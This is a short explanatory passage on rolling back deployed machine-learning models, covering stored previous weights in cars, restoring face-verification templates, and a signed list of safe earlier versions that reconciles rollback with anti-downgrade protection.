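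Rollback, the return to an earlier version, limits the damage once somebody has noticed a problem. It is quickest if each car stores the previous weights, so that it doesn't have to download them again. Operators should practise rollback, because other parts of the system may have changed since the update. A face verification service that has recomputed its templates for the new model must also restore the old templates, so it has to keep a copy of them.

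Rollback also conflicts with ordinary security practice. Many devices block the installation of older software so that an attacker can't bring back a flaw the maker has fixed. To allow rollback and keep this protection, the maker can sign a short list of acceptable earlier versions and remove any that turn out to be unsafe. The list has to include at least one model that doesn't share the suspect data or components, so that the devices have a safe version to return to.
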